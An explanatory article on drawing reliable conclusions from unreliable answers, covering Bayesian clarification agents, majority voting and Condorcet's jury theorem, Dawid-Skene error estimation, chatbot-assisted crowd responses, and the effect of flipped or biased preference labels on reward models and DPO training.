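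*The First Step of Decision Making* (She, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that helps planners describe a business problem before software solves it. The agent records each fact, its source and whether it is settled, so it can keep a doubtful figure without relying on it. Simulated users gave it complete, partial, uncertain, mistaken or conflicting information. Across the five conditions, the agent repaired between 88.9 and 91.6 percent of the descriptions, after an average of 1.8 replies. That is encouraging, but the simulated users signalled their doubts and corrected themselves when the agent asked again, which a confidently mistaken person would not do.

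Other tests include few or no mistaken answers. The user in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) always answers correctly, and in *AppWorld-UL* (2026) reviewers found only 4 incorrect responses out of 312. Given the bird program's drop from 100 to 20 percent, good results with such users are weak evidence of how a system will perform with real ones. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers, by contrast, 9 percent of the simulated user's answers conflicted with the task. Runs containing such an answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others, though some of that gap may reflect harder tasks.

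### Where the method fails

Bayes' rule gives reliable probabilities only if the error rates used in it are accurate. Suppose a program assumes that a user is wrong 10 percent of the time when the true figure is 40 percent. After two independent answers in favour of the bunting, the program will calculate odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of 99 percent. The correct odds are 2.25 to 1, or 69 percent. The program will therefore stop asking too early and report its mistakes with high confidence. Automatic endorsement is the extreme case, since it assumes an error rate of zero. Assuming that users are less reliable than they are does less harm, since it mostly leads to unnecessary questions.

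Repeating a question can inflate the odds even when the error rates are right. If the program asks the same user three times whether the belly is blue and she says yes each time, multiplying the likelihood ratios gives 4.5³, or odds of about 91 to 1. But she is looking at the same shadow each time, so the second and third answers may add nothing, in which case the odds should stay at 4.5 to 1.

A program can easily avoid asking the same question twice, but answers to different questions can also be wrong for the same reason. Bad light affects answers about the belly, the breast and the bird's main colour. Branson and colleagues' program treats these answers as independent once the species is fixed, so it counts one problem with the light as three pieces of evidence. In one of their examples, it still identified the bird correctly after users got all three colours wrong. In another, a badly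 cropped photograph led to a wrong answer about the belly's pattern, and the program misidentified a Parakeet Auklet. The minimum numbers of answers in the table also assume independent errors, so they do not apply to a user whose mistakes all have the same source.

Error rates measured on one group may not fit another. A user with red-green colour blindness may be almost guessing when asked about a red crown, yet the program will give her answer the same weight as a typical worker's. Branson and colleagues' simulations could not reveal this problem, because both the error model and the test answers came from Mechanical Turk workers. Their live study used other people, mostly computer science students, but they did not report how far these people's answers departed from the model. Choudhury and colleagues found that their method kept its advantage when a different language model gave the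 answers, but two language models may resemble each other more than either resembles a confused person.

Agents that learn from experience when to ask can go wrong in a similar way. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes an agent whose training rewarded questions according to how useful the replies were. With a capable simulated user, it asked for clarification on 87 percent of ambiguous requests. With a much weaker one, whose replies matched the intended meaning in one of the eight cases the researchers checked, it asked on 46 percent. Asking less may be sensible with such a user, but an agent that keeps the habit will also fail to question people who could have given it useful answers.

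## When many unreliable answers make a reliable one

A system can also ask several people the same question. Suppose that five respondents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 percent of the time, independently of one another, and the system adopts the majority's answer. It is right whenever at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84

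The 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose which three or which four people are right. The vote is therefore right 84 percent of the time, although no one in the group is right more than 70 percent of the time. If each person is right only 40 percent of the time, the same calculation gives 32 percent, so the system would do better to ask one person. A larger group makes the vote more accurate in the first case and less accurate in the second.

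| Respondents | Majority right, if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right, if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

### Condorcet's two conditions

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved the general result in 1785. It is the first and simplest of what philosophers now call jury theorems, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. It applies to a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter must be more likely to be right than wrong (competence), and one voter's mistake must not make another's more likely (independence). If both conditions hold, adding voters makes the majority more reliable, and its chance of being right approaches 100 percent as the group grows.

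Independence is the harder condition to meet. If all five respondents make the same mistakes, perhaps because the same shadow on the bird misleads them, they are right or wrong together. Their vote is then right 70 percent of the time, as often as one person would be.

Voting also helps less when people share only some of their errors. Suppose three quarters of the photographs are easy, and each person gets them right 90 percent of the time. The rest are misleading, and each person gets them right only 10 percent of the time. Each person is then right 70 percent of the time overall, but the majority gets nearly all the easy photographs right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong. Five votes per photograph raise the accuracy to just under 75 percent, and even five thousand can't raise it above 75.

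Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the two conditions, competence and independence, are in tension. For example, giving every respondent the same field guide should make each of them more competent, but they will then all repeat any error in it.

### Working out who is reliable

A majority vote counts a careless respondent's answer as much as an expert's. If the system had each person's error rates, it could use Bayes' rule to weight their answers, as the bird program does with one user. Usually it doesn't have them, and measuring them would require the right answers, which the system is supposed to find.

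Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way round this while working on errors in patients' medical records. Their method needs several people to answer many of the same questions. In its common form it goes as follows:

1. Guess the true answer to every question, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and count how often each respondent departs from them. Do this separately for each true answer, because someone may be good at recognising buntings and still see buntings everywhere.
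3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer to each question, so that reliable people count for more.
4. Re-estimate the error rates from the new probabilities, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the estimates settle with Ana right 90 percent of the time and three other people each right 60 percent of the time. Ana says a bird is a bunting, and the other three say it isn't. The odds of a bunting start even. Ana's answer multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, and each of the other answers multiplies them by 0.4 / 0.6, or two thirds. The final odds are about 2.7 to 1 in favour of a bunting, so Ana's answer outweighs the other three combined.

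The estimate of Ana's skill comes entirely from how her answers fit with other people's. In *Lean Crowdsourcing*, a system for labelling images, Branson, Van Horn and Perona call agreement between workers "the only viable signal" of skill. But any explanation the method finds for a set of yes-or-no answers has an opposite that fits them equally well. For example, the method might find that Ana is right 90 percent of the time and the others are right 60 percent of the time. If every true answer were switched to its opposite, and Ana were wrong 90 percent of the time and the others wrong 60 percent, we would expect exactly the same clicks, so no number of clicks can rule out this second explanation.

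The method therefore depends on the assumption that respondents are better than chance on the whole. Starting from a majority vote builds in this assumption, because it favours the explanation in which most people are mostly right. If most people are mostly wrong, the method will tend to settle on the wrong answers and rate the few accurate respondents as the worst.

Weighting people by skill can also fail when many of them share the same confusion. For *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, Welinder, Branson and colleagues showed each of 240 photographs to 40 Mechanical Turk workers and asked whether they could see a duck. Some workers could tell ducks from everything else, some also counted grebes as ducks, and a third group counted both grebes and geese. Majority vote, which counts everyone equally, was right on 68.3 percent of the images. GLAD, an existing method that weights workers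 by skill and allows some images to be harder than others, was right on only 60.4 percent. The researchers' own model, which could represent people who attend to different features of a bird, reached 75.4 percent, but that still left about a quarter of the images wrong after 40 answers each.

### Trusting, ignoring or reversing an expert

In another of Welinder and colleagues' tasks, ambiguous instructions led a few workers to swap the two labels. Their model detected the swap and reversed those workers' answers. A system can use consistently wrong answers in this way once the pattern of error is known.

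Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, apply the same idea to preference labels. They give each expert a trust value α and put it into the standard formula for reward models:

P(the expert prefers A to B) = σ(α × (r(A) − r(B)))

With a trust value of 1, this is the ordinary formula. With a value of 0, the expert is equally likely to choose either output regardless of the outputs' scores, so the expert's labels don't affect the reward model. A negative value means the expert tends to prefer the worse output, so training treats each label as a preference for the other output. The system learns the trust values and the scores together, and the experts don't have to judge the same pairs.

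The same symmetry applies here, since changing the sign of every score and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A reward model that settled on the wrong signs would train a system to do the opposite of what the reliable experts wanted. To avoid this, Hosseini and colleagues start with equal trust in everyone and all scores equal, so that the larger camp sets the initial direction. In simulations with ten experts, the system found the right direction about 99 percent of the time when reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones. With one reliable expert against three reversed ones, it never did in 200 runs. Even with three reliable experts and one reversed one, starting from large random scores cut the success rate from 100 to 36 percent.

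When the method works, an expert who reverses every label can be more useful than one who answers at random. The researchers trained a simulated walking robot on 500 comparisons from two reliable experts, two random ones and one who reversed every label, and the robot earned an average reward of 533. When a third random expert replaced the reversed one, the robot earned 263. An expert who reversed only some labels was less useful, because the system mostly learned to ignore that expert.

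These experts were all simulated, and each behaved the same way throughout. The researchers also warn against using negative trust when people have legitimately different preferences. If most annotators like long explanations and one likes short ones, reversing the dissenter's labels would turn them into votes for long ones.

### Questions with known answers

Researchers can avoid relying on the majority by mixing in test questions whose answers they already know. With a few of these, they can tell whether a group is mostly right or mostly wrong.

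A qualifying test can exclude useful respondents. Suppose the test has ten yes-or-no questions and the pass mark is eight. Someone who clicks at random passes about 5 percent of the time, and someone who is right 90 percent of the time passes 93 percent of the time. But a careful person who is right 70 percent of the time fails more often than not, even though five such people would make a fairly good panel.

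The "known" answers used to test annotators can themselves come from annotators. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study in which people labelled quotations about vaccination, used four test items on which earlier annotators had agreed very strongly. Such items are a sensible way to catch people who aren't reading, but a weaker test of how well people will label quotations that divide careful readers. If the earlier annotators shared a mistake, the test would also penalise anyone who avoided it.

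Removing bad respondents can also be expensive. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether people and language models can tell if "they" refers to one person or several, the researchers had to disregard 23 of their 41 crowdworkers. They had paid all 41, so the cost of 100 usable answers rose from $40.98 to $93.33.

### Asking again only when it helps

A fixed number of votes wastes money on easy questions and may be too few for hard ones. *Crowdsourcing Control* (Lin, Mausam and Weld) presents LazySusan, a program that decides after each response whether to buy another or submit its best answer. The decision depends on how likely the current answer is to be right, how serious a mistake would be, and how well each worker has done on earlier questions. The program also accounts for repeated wrong answers, since people often make the same mistake.

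One task was to find the largest odd factor of 860, which is 215. Of the first seven workers, four answered 43 and two answered 215, so a majority vote among those seven would have chosen 43. LazySusan kept collecting answers because the first three workers to answer 43 had poor records. After 14 responses, six workers had answered 215 and five had answered 43, and LazySusan submitted 215.

LazySusan answered 99.25 percent of 134 maths questions correctly, compared with 95.52 percent for majority voting, and cost slightly less. It cut errors by 83.2 percent, though only from six wrong answers to one. In simulations, LazySusan failed on hard questions where most people gave the same wrong answer. The program could not distinguish these from easy questions that most people got right, and each further response increased its confidence in the wrong answer. Lin and colleagues found that this pattern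 was rare among real workers on the tasks they studied.

Using computer vision as another source of evidence can further reduce the number of responses needed. *Lean Crowdsourcing* describes a system that stops requesting labels for an image once the estimated risk of error is low enough. For yes-or-no labels, Branson and colleagues got fewer errors from an average of 1.37 workers per image than from a majority vote of 15.

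### Respondents who see each other's answers

iNaturalist, a website where people identify one another's photographs of wildlife, lets each person see the earlier identifications, so their answers are not independent. Van Horn, Branson and colleagues dealt with this in *Lean Multiclass Crowdsourcing* by estimating how much each person tends to follow the others.

A simplified example with two species shows why this matters. Suppose one person has called a bird a Great Egret. A second person, who would be right 80 percent of the time alone, trusts the first to be right 80 percent of the time and combines the two judgements. If the bird is a Great Egret, the second person will agree about 94 percent of the time. If it is a Snowy Egret, the second person will still agree half the time. Agreement therefore multiplies the odds of a Great Egret by only 1.9, whereas an independent answer of "Great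 Egret" would have multiplied them by 4. Disagreement multiplies the odds of a Snowy Egret by 8.5, because the second person chose that answer despite having a reason to agree with the first.

In one case, three users called a bird a Great Egret and a fourth, with a strong record on similar species, called it a Snowy Egret. The model labeled it a Snowy Egret, which was correct.

Van Horn and colleagues tested their models on 30,000 bird photographs with 98,849 identifications from 5,643 people. The best model made 28 errors, 90 percent fewer than majority voting, and a few of those 28 were mistakes in the reference labels. This model corrected for the influence of earlier answers, but it also allowed for each person's skill and for commonly confused species, so the correction for influence does not explain the full 90 percent. Adding that correction alone to the simplest version of the model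 cut errors by 59 percent. The correction works because iNaturalist records who answered first and what later users could see. A system has no such record when its respondents have privately consulted the same source.

### When respondents ask a chatbot

Paid respondents can now submit a chatbot's answers instead of their own. Suppose two of the original five do this, and the chatbot gives both the same answer, which is right 70 percent of the time, like everyone else's. The majority's accuracy falls from 84 to 78 percent. If three do it, the chatbot's answer is always the majority answer, and accuracy falls to 70 percent. Dawid and Skene's method could make this worse, since it would overestimate the skill of the three because they always agree.

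Copying a better chatbot can make the vote more accurate. If three people copy a chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time, the vote is also right 90 percent of the time, which is better than the vote of five independent people. But researchers could then ask the chatbot directly and avoid paying people to copy it. And if researchers want to know what people prefer, they need people's own answers, however good the chatbot's are.

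How often respondents use AI to write their answers varies widely by platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They recorded keystrokes, pasting and switching between browser tabs, and looked for signs that AI had helped write at least one free-text answer. They found such signs for fewer than 10 percent of participants on Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and for more than 80 percent on Mechanical Turk. These are estimates, because the researchers could not confirm who had used AI. Politely asking people not to use it seemed to work on Prolific, where they detected no use among the 50 people they asked.

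Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) had more direct evidence in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They got 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly to share their chat histories, and matched these against 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. Although 68 percent of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, it contributed to only 1 percent of submissions. Five percent of the workers accounted for 64 percent of the assisted submissions. Researchers approved payment for 99.6 percent of the assisted submissions, including all 60 with a recorded payment decision in studies whose instructions clearly banned AI.

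The 1 percent figure could be too low, because three quarters of these people also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, since everyone in the sample was a regular ChatGPT user. The figure covers every kind of study, and people may use AI more in studies that require writing. Xu and Malkin cite a survey in which 34 percent of participants said they had used a language model for open-ended questions.

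If 1 percent of answers come from a chatbot, distributed at random, a panel of five will contain two or more chatbot answers about once in a thousand questions, which hardly affects a majority vote. At 80 percent, three or more of the five answers will come from a chatbot 94 percent of the time, so the vote will mostly reflect chatbot answers. The bird, duck and maths experiments all used Mechanical Turk workers from before such tools existed, so their results may no longer hold on that platform.

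Chatbots' answers also resemble each other, which matters most for independence. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) compared answers people had written before ChatGPT with answers from language models, and found the models' answers more uniform and more positive. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they thought an AI had written, and 14 of the 44 named high similarity between workers' answers as one of the signs.

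### Automated respondents

An AI agent can also complete a whole survey with no person involved. The political scientist Sean Westwood built one and warned in 2025 that such agents could threaten online survey research altogether, according to the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). They seem to be rare so far. Sehgal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gordon, Rothschild and others that put them at no more than 1 percent of respondents on most platforms. Two of that study's authors work for Prolific and a third used to advise it, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, although an outside researcher called the analysis "rigorous".

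Some checks can still tell agents from people. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) describes an unpublished study in which 98 percent of Prolific respondents passed a video-based test, compared with 17 percent of 240 agent runs. Agents are improving quickly, so that gap may not last.

Many survey respondents who look like bots are people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reported that the researcher Leib Litman traced suspicious survey answers to workers abroad who spoke little English and wanted the fee. People who can't read a question often give nonsense answers, but those answers need not match. A hundred agents running on the same model could all make the same mistake, and a majority vote would count it as a hundred separate votes.

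## Training on answers that are wrong at random

Voting requires several answers to the same question, but engineers who train a chatbot on preference labels often have only one label for each pair of outputs, so they can't use a vote to correct a wrong label. The trained model can still be more accurate than its labels, because it learns what thousands of different pairs have in common.

Suppose engineers collect 10,000 pairs of explanations of why a tomato plant has yellow leaves. In every pair, exactly one explanation names the right cause, and a random 20 percent of the labels favour the other one. A model that always prefers the right cause will agree with 80 percent of the labels. No rule can do better on new pairs, because nothing about a pair shows whether its label is wrong. Training the model to predict labels therefore pushes it towards that rule, and a model that follows it is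 right every time. (Engineers who tested it on more labels from the same people would measure its accuracy as only 80 percent.)

This works only if the model learns a rule, and a large network can instead memorise individual pairs, wrong labels included. Xu and colleagues, in their work on flipped preferences, cite evidence that networks tend to learn general patterns before they fit individual mistakes, which is a reason to stop training early. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) proves that the error rate of a model trained for a limited number of steps can stay close to zero even when almost half the labels are wrong. This requires plenty of labels and a model whose internal representations clearly separate the examples that call for different answers.

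### How flipped labels change the scores

The standard formula for reward models, the Bradley-Terry model, gives the probability p that people prefer output A to output B as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is an output's score and σ is the logistic function. Rearranging gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)), so how often people choose each output determines the gap between the two scores.

Now suppose that each label has an independent chance e of recording the opposite of what the person preferred. The label favours A if the person preferred A and no flip occurred, or if the person preferred B and a flip did occur. The probability of a label for A is therefore

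q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If people prefer A 80 percent of the time and 20 percent of labels flip, the share of labels favoring A, q, is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.68. The true score gap is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, but a reward model trained on these labels will learn a gap of ln(0.68 / 0.32), or 0.75. It understates A's lead but still ranks A first, as it would at any flip rate below one half. At exactly one half, q is 0.5 whatever people prefer, so the labels carry no information. Above one half, the ranking reverses. At a flip rate of 0.6, for example, q is 0.44 and the reward model ranks B first.

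The same formula applies to nonsense responses. An annotator who clicks at random picks the preferred output half the time, so a dataset in which 40 percent of labels are random clicks has a flip rate of 20 percent.

Random flips do some damage even when they leave every ranking in the labels intact, because they shrink large gaps more than small ones. Suppose people choose a sound answer over one with a dangerous mistake 99 percent of the time, and over one with a clumsy sentence 80 percent of the time. The true gaps, in log-odds, are 4.60 and 1.39. With 20 percent of labels flipped, the inferred gaps are 1.35 and 0.75. A reward model that adds up penalties would then score an answer with two clumsy sentences 1.51 below the sound one, and so rank it below the dangerous answer. Labels that compared those two answers directly would help prevent this.

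### The price in data

In the first example, flips multiply A's lead over an even split by 1 − 2e, cutting it from 30 percentage points to 18. Random variation in the share of labels favoring A stays about the same size, and adding labels reduces it only with the square root of their number. Detecting a lead 0.6 times as large with the same confidence therefore takes about 1 / 0.6², or 2.8, times as many labels. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan derived the same factor, 1 / (1 − 2e)², in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) for a training method that corrects for flips.

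| Flip rate | Labels needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |
| 50% | no number is enough |

If one label in five is wrong at random, engineers can compensate by collecting about three times as much data. If 45 percent are wrong, they would need more data than they could usually afford to collect.

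### What happens in practice

Researchers usually test the effect of random errors by flipping a known share of the labels in an existing set of preference labels. They often measure the result as a win rate, which is how often a judge, usually another language model, prefers the trained model's output to a comparison model's.

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) reports such tests for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on the labels. On a dataset of chatbot replies, the trained model's win rate over its starting version was 85.4 percent with no added flips, 80.4 percent with 20 percent of labels flipped and 69.8 percent with 40 percent flipped. On summaries, the win rates were 72.2, 64.6 and 56.1 percent. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, measured how often a small model, Pythia-2.8B, picked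 the better of two replies. Flipping 40 percent of its training labels at random lowered its accuracy from 63.3 to 57.0 percent, so the model inherited only part of the added error.

Reward models show a similar pattern. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes one built on Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B and trained with different shares of random labels. On RewardBench, a standard test of picking the better output, it scored 80.4 percent when a quarter of its labels were random, 75.7 percent when half were, and 53.2 percent, close to guessing, when all were.

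Flipped labels did more harm in other experiments. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Gao, Alon and Metzler in which a 10 percent rise in flipped labels cut the win rate by 30 percent. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) compared DPO on flipped labels with DPO on the original ones, so a win rate of 50 percent would mean no harm. The win rate was 45.9 percent when 10 percent of the labels were flipped and 34.5 percent when 30 percent were.

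Im and Li's experiments suggest one reason for the differences. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on labelled statements about particular attitudes, such as a desire to remove safety precautions. Accuracy started to fall only at high flip rates when the model already represented the two kinds of statement very differently, but at much lower rates when it represented them similarly. A version of the model already trained to follow instructions separated the statements best and was least affected by flips, while a smaller model did worst on both.

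The original labels in these tests also contain mistakes. Im and Li cite an estimate by Wang and others that 25 to 30 percent of the labels are wrong in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human judgements of chatbot replies from the AI company Anthropic. If 25 percent are wrong to begin with, flipping 20 percent of all labels at random raises the share of wrong labels to 35 percent (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2), and flipping 40 percent raises it to 45 percent. Models trained on such data may therefore tolerate more error than the flips alone would introduce.

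### Correcting for a known flip rate

Anyone who knows the flip rate can recover the true preference by inverting the formula: p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e). In the example, (0.68 − 0.2) / 0.6 gives back 0.8. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues built this correction into DPO.

DPO uses the language model's own probabilities as scores. The score of output A is

r(A) = β × ln(π(A) / π₀(A))

Here π(A) is the probability that the model in training writes A, π₀(A) is the probability that the starting model writes it, and β is a constant. An output's score rises as the model becomes more likely to write it, compared with the starting model. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and penalises the model as reward-model training does.

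The corrected version also calculates L(reversed), the penalty the model would have received if the label had been the other way round:

corrected penalty = [(1 − e) × L(recorded) − e × L(reversed)] / (1 − 2e)

When the better output leads by 2, the ordinary penalty is 0.13 for a correct label and 2.13 for a wrong one. With a flip rate of 20 percent, the corrected penalty is −0.54 for a correct label and 2.79 for a wrong one. Four fifths of the labels are correct, so the average corrected penalty is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79, or 0.13, the same as the ordinary penalty when every label is correct. The method does not identify which labels are wrong. Each wrong label pulls the model further in the wrong direction than it would under plain DPO, but the correct labels also pull harder, and there are more of them.

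Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction by training GPT-2 Large, an old language model, to complete film reviews positively. They used 10,000 pairs and flipped 40 percent of the labels. A separate program scored how positive the finished reviews were. Plain DPO averaged 0.99 with clean labels and 0.88 with the flips, while the corrected version averaged 0.99 with the flips. When they trained a reward model instead, the flips lowered the average from 0.99 to 0.78, and the correction raised it to 0.94.

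The researchers added the flips themselves, so they knew the flip rate, e. For real data, they suggest trying several values of e and keeping the one that works best on labels held back from training. Those labels contain mistakes too, but this doesn't matter much if flips are uniform. A model with true accuracy a will agree with a share e + (1 − 2e)a of the held-back labels, so the most accurate model still tends to score highest.

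A wrong guess about the flip rate distorts the scores. If the true rate is 10 percent, people who prefer A 80 percent of the time will label A as better 74 percent of the time. Engineers who assume a rate of 20 percent will estimate the preference for A as (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 90 percent, and inflate the score gap from 1.39 to 2.20.

### Treating wrong labels as outliers

A different approach tries to limit the influence of individual labels that look wrong. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, introduced a method called R3M that gives each comparison its own allowance for error, δ:

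P(recorded choice) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δ)

When a label favours a low-scoring output, a large allowance δ can account for it without any change to the scores. Training adds a penalty proportional to δ so that the method doesn't explain away every label. With this penalty, δ stays at zero unless the chosen output's lead falls below a set threshold. Below that threshold, δ limits how much the label can change the scores.

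R3M makes no assumption about why labels are wrong, and Bukharin and colleagues proved that it can recover the true scores. The proof requires the number of wrong labels to grow more slowly than the dataset. For example, wrong labels could rise from 100 in 10,000 to 1,000 in a million, which lowers their share from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. The condition fails if annotators make mistakes at a steady rate. Luo and colleagues object that in real preference data the share of wrong labels does not shrink as the dataset grows.

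R3M can still help where the proof does not apply. Bukharin and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot on labels that were often wrong when two movements were almost equally good. At the highest noise level, ordinary training earned 36 percent of what a robot trained on the true reward would earn, and R3M earned 65 percent. They also applied R3M to Llama-2 7B without flipping any labels. The model's win rate over the starting model rose from 59.9 to 64.1 percent on chatbot replies and from 57.7 to 62.1 percent on summaries, with Anthropic's Claude 3 as the judge.

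Luo and colleagues' method gives each label a weight between 0 and 1, and at 0 it reverses the label. They proved that it can find the right direction for the scores even when a fixed share of labels is wrong, but only in a simplified model and from a roughly correct starting point. When they fine-tuned a language model, its win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10 to 30 percent.

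They also showed how hard it is to tell whether a single label was flipped. Suppose an engineer knows the true scores, which differ by d, and thinks a label equally likely to be flipped or not. The engineer's best guess will still be wrong with probability 1 / (1 + e^d), where e is the base of natural logarithms, not the flip rate. For a gap of 1.39, that is 20 percent. To be fairly sure of catching every flip among 10,000 labels, the engineer would need gaps of more than about 9.2, at which people would choose the worse output less than once in 10,000 times. Most real comparisons are far closer. Even when training recovers good scores from flipped labels, it can't reliably identify which labels were wrong.

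### Mistakes that depend on the comparison

So far the flip rate has been the same for every pair, but people make more mistakes on hard comparisons. Suppose half the pairs are clear, with a true preference of 95 percent and a flip rate of 5 percent, and half are hard, with a true preference of 60 percent and a flip rate of 35 percent. The average flip rate is 20 percent. A correction that uses this average gives the hard pairs a preference of 55 percent, still below the true 60. It gives the clear pairs 117.5 percent, which is impossible, and training then pushes their scores apart without limit.

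The problem is worse if some kinds of comparison have a flip rate above one half, because the labels then reverse the ranking of those outputs. At a local flip rate of 60 percent, a true preference of 80 percent for A appears as 44 percent, and correcting for the average flip rate of 20 percent lowers it further, to 40 percent. More data also strengthens the mistake, because it makes the reversed ranking look more certain.

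Xu and colleagues tested this case. They gave each pair a flip probability based on features such as the length of the outputs, then flipped the labels of all pairs above a cut-off. Up to 40 percent of the labels were wrong, but nearly all of the mistakes fell on certain kinds of pair. The table shows the share of test pairs that each method ranked correctly when 40 percent of the labels were wrong. HH_Golden and UltraFeedback are preference datasets, and the labels in UltraFeedback came from an AI model.

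| Model and data | Plain DPO | Uniform correction | Correction that varies by pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 58.6% | 56.8% | 98.8% |
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 65.0% | 64.0% | 78.9% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 62.1% | 63.1% | 78.5% |

With no added flips, plain DPO scored 98.9 percent on HH_Golden with the same small model, so these mistakes did far more harm than random ones usually do. The uniform correction was no real help. The last column shows Xu and colleagues' own method, which estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from the lengths of the outputs. It did very well, but the researchers had generated the mistakes with the same type of formula that the method fits, and human mistakes may not follow such a formula.

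Cho and colleagues found a similar contrast when they flipped labels to favour shorter replies. Flipping 10 percent of the labels this way reduced plain DPO's accuracy to 51.7 percent, lower than when 40 percent were flipped at random. These errors are all in the same direction, as they would be if annotators shared a bias.

The effect of wrong labels also depends on how informative the mislabeled comparisons are. In another test by Bukharin and colleagues, the wrong labels were on the clearest comparisons, those with the largest difference in true reward. A simulated running robot still earned 94 percent of the achievable reward when about 6 percent of the labels were wrong. When a quarter were wrong, it earned 9 percent, and R3M raised this only to 21 percent.

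### Estimating how often people are wrong

The flip rate therefore matters, but engineers seldom know it. Estimates for the same data can differ widely. R3M treated only 1.2 percent of the labels in Anthropic's dataset as outliers, although Wang and others had estimated that 25 to 30 percent were wrong. The figures need not conflict, because mistakes on close comparisons barely stand out, so R3M would tend to miss them. R3M flagged 10.8 percent of the labels on the summaries. *PLC-DPO* (2026) reports that an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9 percent of 8,000 labels in UltraFeedback, but those labels came from another AI system.

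None of these figures measures how often two human annotators disagree, and even that would not be enough to determine the flip rate. Suppose everyone agrees which output is better, but each annotator records the wrong one 20 percent of the time. Two annotators will then disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 percent, of pairs. Suppose instead that nobody makes recording mistakes, but the outputs are close enough that each annotator has an 80 percent chance of preferring A. They will again disagree 32 percent of the time. The flip rate to correct for is 20 percent in the first case and zero in the second.

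It can be hard even to say what counts as a mistake. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, examined human labels for a task in which a simulated robotic hand manipulates a pen. People had watched pairs of short movements and chosen the one they thought was better. Their choices contradicted the task's programmed reward 60 percent of the time in one dataset and 55 percent in the other. Yang and colleagues call these disagreements noise and say they limited the results.

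If more than half of the labels had been flipped at random, the hand should have learned to do the opposite of the task. Yet hands trained on these labels with the paper's method scored 70 and 89, while those trained with a competing method scored about 5 and 14. These scores don't prove that the labels were good, because the training also rewarded the hand for copying movements in its recorded data, which may explain much of its success.

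People who guessed on every pair would contradict the reward about half the time. With only 100 labels, a contradiction rate of 55 percent would be unremarkable and 60 percent slightly surprising. With 1,000 labels, guessing could not plausibly produce either rate, and it would be more likely that people were judging by a different standard. For instance, they might have preferred smooth movements, while the reward added up points for the pen's position. Yang and colleagues themselves justify learning from people because programmed rewards often fail to capture the purpose of a task, so it is odd to treat the reward as the truth whenever people disagree with it.

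Asking people for the same judgements twice would help show whether they were guessing or using a different standard. If they were guessing, they would often contradict themselves, whereas people using a different standard would mostly repeat their answers. If the standard was different, the 60 percent is an error rate only if the engineers have decided that the programmed reward is what they want.

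Collecting labels from more people reduces the effect of random errors but not of persistent ones. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied a system that learns over K rounds from M sources of labels. Each source may deviate persistently from the ideal preferences, up to a total of ω over all the rounds. They proved that the reward lost through learning can be held to roughly √(K/M) + ω. Over 10,000 rounds, going from 1 source to 100 cuts the first term from 100 to 10, but if ω is 50, it stays at 50. They also constructed a case in which a system that treats all the labels as unbiased can lose on the order of ω√K, or 5,000 in this example.

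## Training on answers that are wrong in the same direction

If random errors flip fewer than half the labels, most of the labels still favor the better output. A bias that annotators share can lead most of them to favor the worse output, and collecting more labels does not correct it.

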